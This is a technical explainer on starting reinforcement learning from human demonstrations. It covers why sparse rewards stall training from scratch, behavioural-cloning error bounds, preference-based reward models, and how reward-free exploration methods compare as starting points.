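# Starting reinforcement learning from human demonstrations: why it helps when rewards are rare, and what exploration and preferences can do without it

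## What does it mean to start reinforcement learning from demonstrations?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves at a task by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward when things go well, and adjusts itself to make the actions that led to the reward more likely. A program that starts from demonstrations first learns to copy recordings of people (or some other competent player) doing the task, then begins trial and error from that copy instead of from random behaviour. For example, the developers of the Go program AlphaGo first trained a network to predict the moves in a dataset of 30 million expert actions, then improved it through self-play (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017, *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*). *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes this sequence as standard practice in fields from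 robotics to language.

### A game with a distant first reward

Take Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player guides a figure through a series of chambers, collecting keys and dodging enemies. The *agent* is the program that plays. At every time step it receives an *observation* and sends back an *action*. In the set-up of Hester and colleagues the observation is a stack of four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and the agent picks one of 18 actions. The *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the agent's action or action probabilities for what it observes; in symbols, $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability of action $a$ on observation $o$. An *episode* is one play of the game from start to finish, and a *trajectory* is its sequence of observations and actions. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with a discount on later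 ones:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the length of the episode, and $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice for Atari, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward received immediately. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms also train a *value function*, which estimates the expected return from a given situation, or from a given action in that situation.

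The first reward in Montezuma's Revenge comes from reaching a key. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump to a raised platform, climb down a second ladder, walk left, jump to avoid an enemy and climb another ladder to get it. This is a *sparse reward*, one that stays at zero until the agent completes a long sequence of mostly correct actions. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) estimate that uniformly random play earns about one reward every half a million steps. DQN, an agent that learns action values with a neural network and explores by taking occasional random actions, still scored 0 after 200 million frames.

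### Copying the demonstrator

A *demonstration* is a recording of someone doing the task, usually observations paired with actions. *Behavioural cloning* turns a collection $D$ of such pairs into an ordinary prediction exercise: given the observation, predict the demonstrator's action. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions,

$$L_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(o,a)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

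where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy network. A fresh network that spreads its probability evenly over 18 actions pays $\log 18 \approx 2.89$ for each recorded step. Once it gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.9, it pays 0.11.

This sum contains no reward, so the recordings don't need to include one. The network also doesn't have to play the game while it trains, because the observations have already been collected. Training can use every recorded step to adjust the network's weights, including the steps before the key, where reinforcement learning would have had no reward to learn from. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), which applied this loss to Minecraft, also notes that cloning avoids the exploration bottleneck because the model doesn't have to play. The person who made the recording had already explored and found the way to the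 key, and cloning trains the network to copy what they did.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the loss a more exact reading, as maximum likelihood estimation over whole trajectories. Suppose the observation contains everything relevant about the state of the game. The probability of a trajectory is then a product of two kinds of factor, the policy's probability for each action and the game's probability for each next observation:

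$$P_\theta = P(o_1)\prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\, P(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The game's terms do not contain $\theta$, so they drop out of the minimisation, leaving the cloning loss. The learner can therefore fit the demonstrator's distribution over entire games without a model of how the game works.

There is a well-known weakness. A copy that makes a small mistake can land in a situation absent from the recordings, where its next guess is worse, and so on down the episode. The older analysis of cloning accordingly has the shortfall in return growing with the square of the episode's length. Foster and colleagues show that this is too pessimistic in some cases. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner chooses among a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the demonstrator's, then with probability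 at least $1-\delta$ the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $R$ is the largest possible total reward. Episode length does not appear. For a task with one reward at the end, and a single network that handles every step, longer episodes therefore do not by themselves call for more demonstrations. People are less consistent than the theorem requires, though, and for a demonstrator who varies the proven rate is slower, of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the paper's Atari experiment the demonstrator was itself an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

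For a policy that will go on to further training, its own score is only part of what matters. The other part is *coverage*: how much probability the starting policy gives to the states and actions that a good policy needs. Wagenmaker and colleagues define a version relative to the demonstrator's policy $\pi^\beta$. A policy has coverage $c > 0$ if, in every state $s$ and for every action $a$,

$$\pi(a \mid s) \ge c\,\pi^\beta(a \mid s)$$

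A policy that meets this condition may need $1/c$ times as many samples as the demonstrator to try one of the demonstrator's actions. This coverage does not guarantee improvement, but in some environments it is necessary even to match the demonstrator.

Cloning can fail the condition outright. The simplest learner keeps a table of how often the demonstrator took each action in each state, and gives probability zero to any action missing from a state's records. Suppose the demonstrator takes a crucial action on one visit in 20, and the records hold ten visits. The chance that the action never appears is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, in which case the learner will never try it during later trial and error with that policy. A neural network seldom outputs an exact zero, but a probability close to zero is nearly as bad when every trial takes time.

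### Judging clips instead of playing

Some tasks have no reward to program. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg, where it is not clear how to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensors. The method in the paper uses *preference comparisons* instead. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marks one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The method discards pairs marked as impossible to compare.

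From the rest, a second neural network, the *reward model*, learns to assign a reward $\hat r(o,a)$ to each step. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the sums of these predicted rewards over the two clips. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, then gives the probability that the person prefers the first:

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Chess ratings of the Elo type work similarly, with the gap between two players' points predicting how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the cross-entropy between its predictions and the person's answers,

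$$L_{\mathrm{RM}} = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1)\right]$$

with $(\mu_1,\mu_2)$ equal to $(1,0)$ if the person chose the first clip, $(0,1)$ for the second and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie.

Suppose the figure climbs down the ladder in the first clip and hops on the spot in the second, and the reward model's predicted rewards for the clips sum to $R_1 = 1.2$ and $R_2 = 0.2$. Then $\hat P(1 \succ 2) = 3.32/(3.32+1.22) \approx 0.73$. If the person prefers the climb, the pair adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. If the person prefers the hop, it adds 1.31, and training pushes the two sums towards each other. Sums of 11.2 and 10.2 would also give 0.73, because the formula depends only on their difference. Comparisons therefore don't determine the reward's zero point, and Christiano and colleagues rescale the predictions to a mean of zero and a constant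 spread before using them. They also assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers 0.73 to 0.71 in this example and keeps the predicted probability from exceeding 0.95, however much the two sums differ.

The agent then maximises the predicted reward with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, as it would a game score. The policy plays, a person sees a selection of clips, their answers update the reward model, and the cycle repeats with the updated model supplying the reward. People in these experiments gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment. But the clips come from the agent's own play. If the agent never leaves the top of the first ladder, the key appears in none of the clips, so a person cannot express a preference for getting it.

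### Three starts and two signals

*Reward-free exploration* is a training phase in which the agent gathers experience without any task reward. The agent usually maximises an *intrinsic reward* instead, a signal computed from its own experience, such as the novelty of a state or the error of a network that predicts the next observation. This phase can produce a policy for later training to start from. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) defines a formal version, in which the phase produces a dataset good enough to compute a near-optimal policy for any reward function given afterwards.

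Training can therefore start from random weights, a policy trained on intrinsic reward, or a cloned policy. Starting from either of the last two is called a *warm start*. Training then uses either a programmed reward, such as the game's score, or a reward model learned from comparisons. Researchers have tried all six combinations of starting point and reward.

Christiano and colleagues started from random weights and trained with a learned reward model. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for agents that first train on intrinsic reward. Simulated walkers and a robot arm train this way for up to two million steps, then for 100,000 steps on one of twelve tasks with a programmed reward. A comparison agent trains on the same task for 100,000 steps from random weights. In *PEBBLE* (2021), the agent first uses intrinsic reward to practise reaching diverse states, so that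 the first clips people compare are more informative than clips of random play would be. Baker and colleagues started from a cloned policy and trained on a programmed reward. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) also started from a cloned policy but used a learned reward model.

| Start | Programmed reward | Learned reward model |
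|---|---|---|
| Random weights | DQN on Montezuma's Revenge | Christiano and colleagues |
| Policy trained on intrinsic reward | Laskin and colleagues | *PEBBLE* |
| Cloned policy | AlphaGo; Baker and colleagues | Ibarz and colleagues |

We can only tell what a start contributes by comparing starts within a column, where the signal is fixed. Even then, an intrinsic start requires steps in the environment, which are easy to collect in a simulator but hard to collect on a real robot, while a cloned start requires time from people who can already do the task.

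### Other uses of the same recordings

In a pure warm start, only the network's weights carry over from the demonstrations to reinforcement learning. Khan, Dixit and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Blindfolded Controller*, where a pretrained model that chooses actions from a text description replaces the human demonstrator. They trained a network to clone a single successful landing in the simulated game Lunar Lander, copied its weights into a standard reinforcement learning agent, and did not use the recording again. The agent reached an average return of 200 after 216,000 steps, while the same algorithm starting from random weights did not reach that level in a million steps. Cloning teaches actions and not values, so only the policy had a head start and the value function began untrained.

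Hester and colleagues use demonstrations in a second way as well. Their agent learns from a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that training samples over and over. The agent's own steps eventually make room for newer ones, but the demonstrations stay in the buffer permanently, and the pressure to imitate them continues throughout training. The imitation loss also differs from the one above, because this agent has a value network $Q$ and no separate policy network:

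$$J_E(Q) = \max_a \left[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\right] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action, and the margin $l$ is zero for that action and positive for every other. The loss is zero only when the value of the demonstrator's action exceeds that of every other action by at least the margin. Ibarz and colleagues adopted both the loss and the permanent storage of demonstrations. When such an agent does well, the warm start and the continued rehearsal of demonstrations both contribute, and we can't tell from its final score how much each helped.

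Demonstrations can also supply the reward signal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour, then trains an agent on that function. The agent may well start from random weights, in which case the demonstrations shape the reward it is trained on but give it no initial skill. Demonstrations can also provide both. In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues started from a cloned policy and also trained the reward model to rank demonstration clips above the agent's early ones.

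Salimans and Chen used one recording of Montezuma's Revenge as a source of starting positions, without training the agent to imitate it. They started the agent just short of the recording's end and moved the starting point back towards the opening screen as the agent succeeded. Unlike cloning, this method requires a game that can restart from any saved moment.

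## Why does training from scratch fail when rewards are rare?

Reinforcement learning changes a policy by comparing how well its attempts turned out. If every attempt scores zero, the usual algorithms have no differences in reward to learn from.

### No reward, no update

Policy-gradient methods adjust the weights $\theta$ of the policy network directly. The simplest version plays $N$ episodes and estimates the direction in which the expected return rises fastest:

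$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})$$

Here $G_i$ is the return of episode $i$, and the inner sum is the change in weights that would make that episode's actions more likely. If all $N$ returns are zero, every term is zero and the weights don't change. Subtracting the average return from each $G_i$, a common way to reduce noise, makes no difference, because the average is zero too. Many algorithms instead subtract the prediction of a learned value function. An untrained value function outputs arbitrary numbers, so the weights change at first, but in directions unrelated to the task.

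Value learning gets stuck in a similar way. Q-learning stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows action $a$ in state $s$, and after each step moves it a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a better-informed estimate $y$, which combines the reward with the value of the best action in the next state $s'$:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b), \qquad Q_{\mathrm{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,y$$

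If all estimates are zero and $r = 0$, $y$ is also zero and the estimates don't change. All actions then tie for the highest value, so an agent that breaks ties at random acts at random. Even a first success changes only the estimate for the last step. The estimate for the step before it rises when the agent next takes that step or when training replays it from memory, and so on back to the start.

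In Montezuma's Revenge, random play earns about one reward every 500,000 steps, so a learner that updates every 2,000 steps would see a reward in roughly one of every 250 updates.

Small penalties for acting can make the problem worse. In the simulated task Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and it is penalised slightly for using its engine. Khan and colleagues trained an agent on this task with PPO (proximal policy optimisation). Starting from random weights, the agent learned to avoid the penalty by standing still, which raised its return to zero and kept it there. PPO from scratch failed completely in four of their seven tasks. When it started from an imitated policy, PPO succeeded in all four from the first checkpoint. It reached the goal in every evaluation episode of Mountain Car, in about 98% of episodes in a small maze, and in three quarters of episodes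 in a larger one.

### Sixty correct actions in a row

Baker and colleagues give an example from Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build with them. To collect one log, a player already facing a tree must take 60 consecutive attack actions, which a human does by holding down a button for three seconds. If the policy attacks with probability $p$ at each step, an attempt succeeds with probability $p^{60}$.

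| Chance of the right action at each step | Chance of a log | Attempts per log |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | $8.7 \times 10^{-19}$ | about $10^{18}$ |
| 75% | $3.2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 31 million |
| 90% | 0.18% | 556 |
| 95% | 4.6% | 22 |
| 99% | 55% | 1.8 |

The random policy can start again as soon as it breaks a run, but it still needs $2^{61}-2$ steps on average to complete a run of 60. At the game's 20 actions per second, that is about 3.7 billion years. The actual wait would be longer, since random mouse movements would also turn the character away from the tree.

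A clone that is right 95% of the time fails on most attempts too. But 100 attempts will contain about five successes, and at least one with probability 99%, so the policy gradient is no longer zero. Reinforcing those successes raises $p$, and going from 95% to 99% makes a log twelve times as likely. When the error rate $\epsilon = 1-p$ is small, the success probability is about $e^{-60\epsilon}$. Cloning therefore only has to reduce the expected number of mistakes per attempt to a few.

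Multiplying 60 equal factors assumes that the chance of a correct action is the same at every step, whatever happened before. Real clones break this assumption, so they can succeed more or less often than the product suggests. A person who has held the button for a second will almost always keep holding it, and a network that receives recent frames can learn this pattern, which makes its mistakes bunch together. In the extreme case, 5% of attempts are wrong at every step and the rest are flawless, so the clone is 95% accurate at each step and gets a log in 95% of attempts. But a clone that always lets go when cracks appear in the wood might be right on 59 steps out of 60 and never get a log. With 99% accuracy at each of the 60 steps, the success rate could be anywhere between 40% and 99%. The table shows how steeply success depends on accuracy, but it doesn't reliably predict how often a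 particular clone will succeed.

### Off the demonstrator's path

The clone loses at most three seconds from a slip at the tree. In other tasks errors can compound, because one slip may take the clone off the recorded path permanently. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the quadratic bound on the resulting shortfall.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) contains a short version of the argument. Suppose the demonstrator earns 1 point at each of $H$ steps. The clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and after its first error it is lost and earns nothing more. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs the remaining $H-t+1$ points, so the expected loss is

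$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\le\; \min\{H,\ \epsilon H^2\}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, an episode of 60 steps loses 15 points on average, and an episode of 120 steps loses 51. If each error lost only the point for its own step, the average losses would be 0.6 and 1.2.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the formal theorem, which bounds the clone's extra cost by $\epsilon H^2$ for any task whose cost per step lies between 0 and 1. Here $\epsilon$ is the clone's error rate in the states that the demonstrator visits. The theorem assumes nothing about the clone's behaviour in other states, so the bound has to cover the worst case there. In some problems the extra cost does grow quadratically with $H$, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions.

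The square in the classical bound depends on rewards arriving at every step. Foster and colleagues write the bound as proportional to $RH\epsilon$, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. If rewards arrive at every step, $R = H$ and the bound grows with $H^2$. With a single reward of 1 at the end, $R = 1$ and the bound grows only linearly. For the clone that is right 99% of the time, it allows a shortfall of up to $60 \times 0.01 = 0.6$, compared with the 0.45 calculated above.

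Another assumption is that mistakes are recoverable. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove a bound of $uH\epsilon$, which is linear in $H$ when $u$ doesn't grow with the episode. At the tree, $u$ is at most the progress on one log. But $\epsilon$ here is the error rate in the states the learner visits, which ordinary cloning doesn't control. Their algorithm, DAgger (dataset aggregation), controls it by running the current policy, asking the demonstrator for the right action in each state the policy reached, adding the answers to the dataset and training again. A human demonstrator therefore has to choose actions for a game that the policy is playing badly.

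Without such assumptions, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can avoid the $H^2$ growth, even if it can query the demonstrator during training. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) gives the worst case as $|\mathcal S|H^2/N$ for $|\mathcal S|$ states and $N$ demonstrations, which cloning already matches when the demonstrator is deterministic. These bounds are compatible with the result of Foster and colleagues that episode length need not matter, because the two settings differ in what the learner has to learn. If the right action in a state can change from step to step, the learner needs a separate table for each of the $H$ steps, so longer episodes give it more to learn. When a single network covers all steps, it learns from every recorded action, so the extra steps provide more training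 data.

A recent experiment with Klask illustrates the problem. In this tabletop game, two players use magnets under the board to move pegs and knock a ball into each other's goal. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) cloned 27 minutes of human play on a robotic version of the game. The cloned policy learned to track the ball, but in simulation its peg drifted to the walls, where people seldom put theirs. Once a collision pushed the peg into an unfamiliar region, the policy could not recover.

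Sohm and colleagues then cloned a simulated expert, using between 80,000 and 5 million recorded steps. With more data, the variance explained by the clone's predictions on unseen expert states rose from 44% to 67%. In play, however, the clone stayed about 0.015 goals per episode behind the expert at every dataset size. Compounding error would produce this pattern, but it may not be the only cause. The opponent also affects where the peg ends up, and the study used one small network throughout.

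Reinforcement learning addresses this problem by collecting experience wherever the current policy goes, including the places the demonstrator avoided, and learning from the reward instead of the demonstrator's corrections. The clone only has to be good enough to obtain some rewards.

### Coverage over a whole episode

A policy can satisfy the coverage condition of Wagenmaker and colleagues and still almost never complete a long task, because the condition compares action probabilities one state at a time. For example, a uniformly random policy over 18 actions satisfies it in every state with $c = 1/18$. If a task needs 20 particular actions in a row, that policy completes it only about once in $10^{25}$ attempts.

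*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) uses a measure that adds up over the episode. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The trajectory version sums it over the steps of an episode played by the demonstrator $\pi^E$:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{traj}}(\pi^E \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^E_h(s_h)\,\|\,\pi_h(s_h)\big)\right]$$

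If the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation, each term is $-\log$ of the probability the policy gives to that action, and the sum is the expected cloning loss for one episode. In the log example, this loss is $60 \log 2 \approx 41.6$ for the random policy, 3.1 for the clone at 95% and 0.6 for the clone at 99%.

If the demonstrator always succeeds, a policy at divergence $K$ succeeds with probability at least $e^{-K}$. Substituting the three values of $K$ gives the chances in the table. Lowering the cloning loss by one unit per episode therefore multiplies the guaranteed success rate by about 2.7, so a modest improvement in imitation can determine whether reinforcement learning gets started.

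The divergence is infinite if the clone gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does. The paper avoids this by adding one imaginary observation of every action:

$$\pi^{\mathrm{BC}}(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)+1}{N(s)+A}$$

where $N(s)$ counts the visits to state $s$ in the records, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the demonstrator took action $a$ there, and $A$ is the number of actions. With 18 actions, the clone now tries an action that is missing from ten recorded visits with probability 1/28, or 3.6%. The price is a blurred copy of everything else. An action that the demonstrator took on all ten visits gets only 11/28, or 39%, and it takes 1,000 recorded visits to bring this up to 98%. More demonstrations relax the trade-off. For a game with $S$ states, the paper proves that the divergence falls in proportion to $SAH/N^E$, up to logarithmic factors, where $N^E$ is the number of demonstrations,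 and that no method can do much better.

### Trading demonstrations for trial and error

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* goes on to calculate how much trial and error the demonstrations save. The method first clones the demonstrator. It then runs reinforcement learning with a *KL penalty*, a training term that charges the policy for moving its action probabilities away from those of a reference policy, here the clone. Training maximises

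$$V^{\pi} - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{traj}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\mathrm{BC}})$$

where $V^\pi$ is the expected return and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The final policy falls short of the best possible return by at most

$$\varepsilon_E + \varepsilon_{RL} + \lambda K$$

The first term is the demonstrator's shortfall. The second is how far training falls short of the optimum of the penalised objective. $K$ is the clone's divergence from the demonstrator.

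More demonstrations make $K$ smaller, so $\lambda$ can grow in proportion to $N^E$ without increasing the last term. A stronger penalty makes the search easier, because it singles out a best policy near the clone. The number of episodes needed to solve the penalised problem to precision $\varepsilon$ falls as $1/(\lambda\varepsilon)$. Together these give a total of order

$$\frac{H^6 S^3 A^2}{N^E\, \varepsilon^2}$$

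episodes, again ignoring logarithms. Twice as many demonstrations halve the bound on trial and error.

This guarantee requires the demonstrator's shortfall to be at most half the target $\varepsilon$, so the demonstrations must come from someone nearly as good as the policy we want. The environment must have a finite number of states, or else rewards and transitions that are linear in known features. In the linear case, the demonstrator's log-probabilities must also be linear in those features. The learner must also add an exploration bonus for transitions it has rarely tried, which ordinary PPO does not do. The bound is useful only for showing how it scales, because with 60 steps, 1,000 states and 18 actions, the numerator is about $10^{22}$. Without demonstrations, the best rates also scale as $1/\varepsilon^2$, but with different powers of $H$, $S$ and $A$, so a few demonstrations may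 not improve the guarantee.

The result extends to preference comparisons. The clone plays pairs of whole episodes, and a person picks the better one in each pair. A reward model fitted to these choices replaces the programmed reward, while the KL penalty stays. The number of further episodes needed has the same order as before if there are at least about $\zeta SA/\varepsilon$ comparisons and $H^2SA/\varepsilon$ demonstrations.

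The factor $\zeta$ reflects how little we learn from a comparison when one episode is far better than the other, since almost everyone then gives the same answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\zeta$ is about 5 if total rewards differ by at most 1, but about 22,000 if they can differ by 10. The demonstrations put successful behaviour into the episodes that people compare and, through the penalty, keep the final policy close to the behaviour on which the reward model was trained.

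If the demonstrator is deterministic, the required number of demonstrations is already enough for the clone alone to come within order $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, so the preference stage does not improve the guarantee. The preference stage helps when the demonstrator varies and is not quite optimal. Cloning alone is then only guaranteed to come within order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the optimum, for instance 0.1 where the full method would reach 0.01. This case is more realistic, because human players usually vary and make mistakes.

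### Values from a handful of demonstrations

A cloned policy supplies actions but no values. *Fill in the Blanks* (Basiri Azad and Boedecker, 2025) instead uses demonstrations to fill in the Q-learning table. If a recording reaches the goal at step $T$ and earns a reward of 1 there, the discounted return from step $t$ is $\gamma^{T-t}$. The method enters this number as $Q(s_t,a_t)$ for every recorded step, leaves all other entries at zero and runs ordinary Q-learning, which then no longer has to propagate the reward back from the goal one step at a time. The recording need not be efficient. In a deterministic task, a roundabout route gives values that are too low but still exceed the zeros around them.

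They tested this on three versions of FrozenLake, a grid on which the agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice, and measured the share of the agent's moves that differed from the optimal one. With four actions and starting from a table of zeros, this share was about 75% in every version. After a single demonstration, it was 59% on the easy grid, 26% on the medium one and 38% on the hard one. The demonstration covers only some of the squares, and if every square counted equally, the shares would be 70%, 58% and 62%. The agent does better because it spends more time near the recorded route.

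The value of early steps depends heavily on the discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first step of a 100-step recording gets a value of 0.37. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it gets 0.006 (the paper misprints this as $2 \times 10^{-5}$), which is easy to lose among the arbitrary outputs of an untrained network.

With neural networks instead of the table, the method learned to solve sparse-reward versions of Lunar Lander and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, from ten demonstrations. One demonstration was also enough to solve the task, though learning was slower. TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, failed on both without demonstrations. Filling half of each training batch with recorded steps helped little, because nearly all of those steps have a reward of zero. These results come from three random seeds and demonstrations by a trained agent, not by people. They also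 don't isolate the effect of the starting values, because the network keeps training on the demonstrations to avoid forgetting them.

### When the reward already guides the agent

If training from scratch fails because there is too little reward to learn from, starting from a cloned policy should help less when rewards are frequent. Sohm and colleagues tested this in simulated Klask by training policies from random weights and from a clone, each with a sparse and a dense reward. The sparse reward added 10 points for scoring a goal and subtracted 10 for conceding one. The dense reward also added terms for moving the ball towards the opponent's goal, hitting it, shooting past the middle line and keeping it moving fast, and subtracted 10 points whenever either player's peg fell into a goal. All runs used PPO, with five random seeds per condition, and each trained policy played 1,000 episodes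 against a fixed expert.

| Reward | Start | Episodes ending with the agent's peg in its own goal | Mean episode length (steps) | Goals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Random | 34% | 97.9 | 0.123 |
| Sparse | Cloned | 13% | 136.3 | 0.138 |
| Dense | Random | 5.1% | 153.2 | 0.130 |
| Dense | Cloned | 6.7% | 149.9 | 0.128 |

With the sparse reward, the cloned starts did better than the random starts on every measure, but only the difference in episode length, 38.4 steps (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 74.5), is statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence is weak because results varied so much between seeds. Two of the five random starts collapsed, dropping the peg into their own goal in 56% and 49% of episodes, while the other three did so in 18% to 29%. None of the cloned starts exceeded 24%. Cloning seems to have prevented occasional collapses more than it improved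 a typical run.

With the dense reward, Sohm and colleagues found that starting from the clone had no detectable effect on any measure. An early comparison with one seed and a different opponent had suggested that the clone did harm, but the apparent harm disappeared with five seeds and the expert as opponent. A comparison with five seeds could still easily miss a small effect in either direction. Khan and colleagues found similar results in a simulated driving task where PPO learns quickly from scratch. PPO reached a return of 21.7 from random weights, 21.5 from a clone, and 22.9 from a clone that had also been trained with rounds of DAgger.

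The Klask result fits the theory, but it is a mild test. Agents that started at random scored about one goal every eight episodes under the sparse reward, so rewards were far more common than they would be if each required 60 correct actions in a row. The two rewards also differ in how they treat an agent that drops its peg into its own goal. The sparse reward ends the episode without a penalty, while the dense reward punishes the mistake as heavily as conceding. The clone's largest apparent benefit was avoiding this mistake, and the penalty alone might have been enough to teach agents to avoid it.

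## Why does exploration without reward often make a poor starting policy?

Reward-free exploration needs no demonstrator, so it would be a more convenient starting point than demonstrations if its policies reached rewards often enough for reinforcement learning to start working. Some do, but in the main benchmark for these methods, others learned new tasks no faster than randomly initialized ones, and half of the comparisons showed no benefit from exploring for longer.

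### Rewards for novelty, variety and coverage

*Random network distillation* (RND) rewards prediction error. It feeds each observation $o$ to two networks. The network $\bar f$ has random weights that never change, and the network $f$ trains to reproduce the output of $\bar f$ on the observations the agent has collected. The reward is the remaining error:

$$r_{\mathrm{RND}}(o) = \lVert f(o) - \bar f(o)\rVert^2$$

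Suppose the fixed network turns the screen of a new chamber into the numbers (0.3, −1.2), while the predictor gives (0.1, −0.2). The reward is the squared error, $0.2^2 + 1.0^2 = 1.04$. After many visits the predictor might give (0.29, −1.19), and the reward falls to 0.0002. The fixed network's outputs are meaningless in themselves, but a predictor can usually match them only on observations similar to its training data, so a large error indicates that the place is unfamiliar.

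*Diversity Is All You Need* (DIAYN) tries to discover a set of distinct skills. In the version that Laskin and colleagues tested, the agent draws one of 16 skill numbers $w$ at random every 50 steps, and the policy receives this number along with the observation. Another network, the discriminator $q(w \mid o)$, guesses from the observation which skill the agent is using. The reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{DIAYN}}(o,w) = \log q(w \mid o) - \log p(w)$$

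with $p(w) = 1/16$. If the discriminator is guessing at chance level, the agent earns 0. If it is certain and correct, the agent earns $\log 16 \approx 2.77$. The policy therefore learns to produce observations that identify the skill, such as leaning left under skill 3 and right under skill 8.

Coverage methods try to spread visits evenly over the states. They measure evenness by the *entropy* of the visits, $-\sum_s d(s)\log d(s)$, where $d(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends in state $s$. With $N$ states, entropy reaches its maximum of $\log N$ when every state gets an equal share. Counting visits doesn't work well for images, because the same screen seldom appears twice. Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, measure crowding instead. Their method, Active Pre-Training (APT), compresses each image into a short vector $z$ with $n$ components and finds its $k$ nearest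 neighbours $z_1,\dots,z_k$ in a sample of past experience. The reward grows with the distance to them:

$$r_{\mathrm{APT}}(z) = \log\Big(1 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert z - z_j\rVert^{n}\Big)$$

For example, with two components and three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, the reward is $\log(1 + 14/3) \approx 1.73$. If the neighbours are ten times closer, the reward is 0.05. The agent earns more in thinly populated regions, and moving there spreads its collected experience more evenly.

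### The 2021 benchmark

Liu and Abbeel reported that APT reached human-level scores on 12 Atari games after a long phase without reward and a short one with it. On a set of 26 games, it improved on the same algorithm without pre-training by 54%. But in their simulated control tasks, an older method that gives a bonus for rarely visited states did no better than training from scratch, even after five million steps without reward.

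Laskin and colleagues compared eight methods that used the same learning algorithm and differed only in their intrinsic reward. The twelve tasks included standing and running for a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, and reaching a particular corner for a robot arm. To test whether longer exploration helped, they saved each agent after 100,000, 500,000, one million and two million reward-free steps, then trained the saved agents for 100,000 steps on each task. They used ten random seeds. Some agents received exact coordinates and others received camera images. A task counted as solved if the agent matched one that had trained on that task for two million steps.

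No method solved the benchmark, and the best reached 40% to 70% of the target level. Random weights were competitive with most of the methods in runs with exact coordinates but fell behind in runs with camera images. The averages below come from the runs with exact coordinates and cover the four tasks of each body. ICM (intrinsic curiosity module) rewards errors in predicting the next state, and Disagreement rewards differences between several such predictions.

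| Start | Four-legged robot, after 100,000 reward-free steps | Four-legged robot, after 2 million | Arm, after 100,000 | Arm, after 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights (no pre-training) | 254 | 254 | 100 | 100 |
| ICM | 265 | 203 | 146 | 120 |
| Disagreement | 286 | 673 | 145 | 128 |
| RND | 315 | 671 | 148 | 113 |
| APT | 307 | 464 | 144 | 113 |

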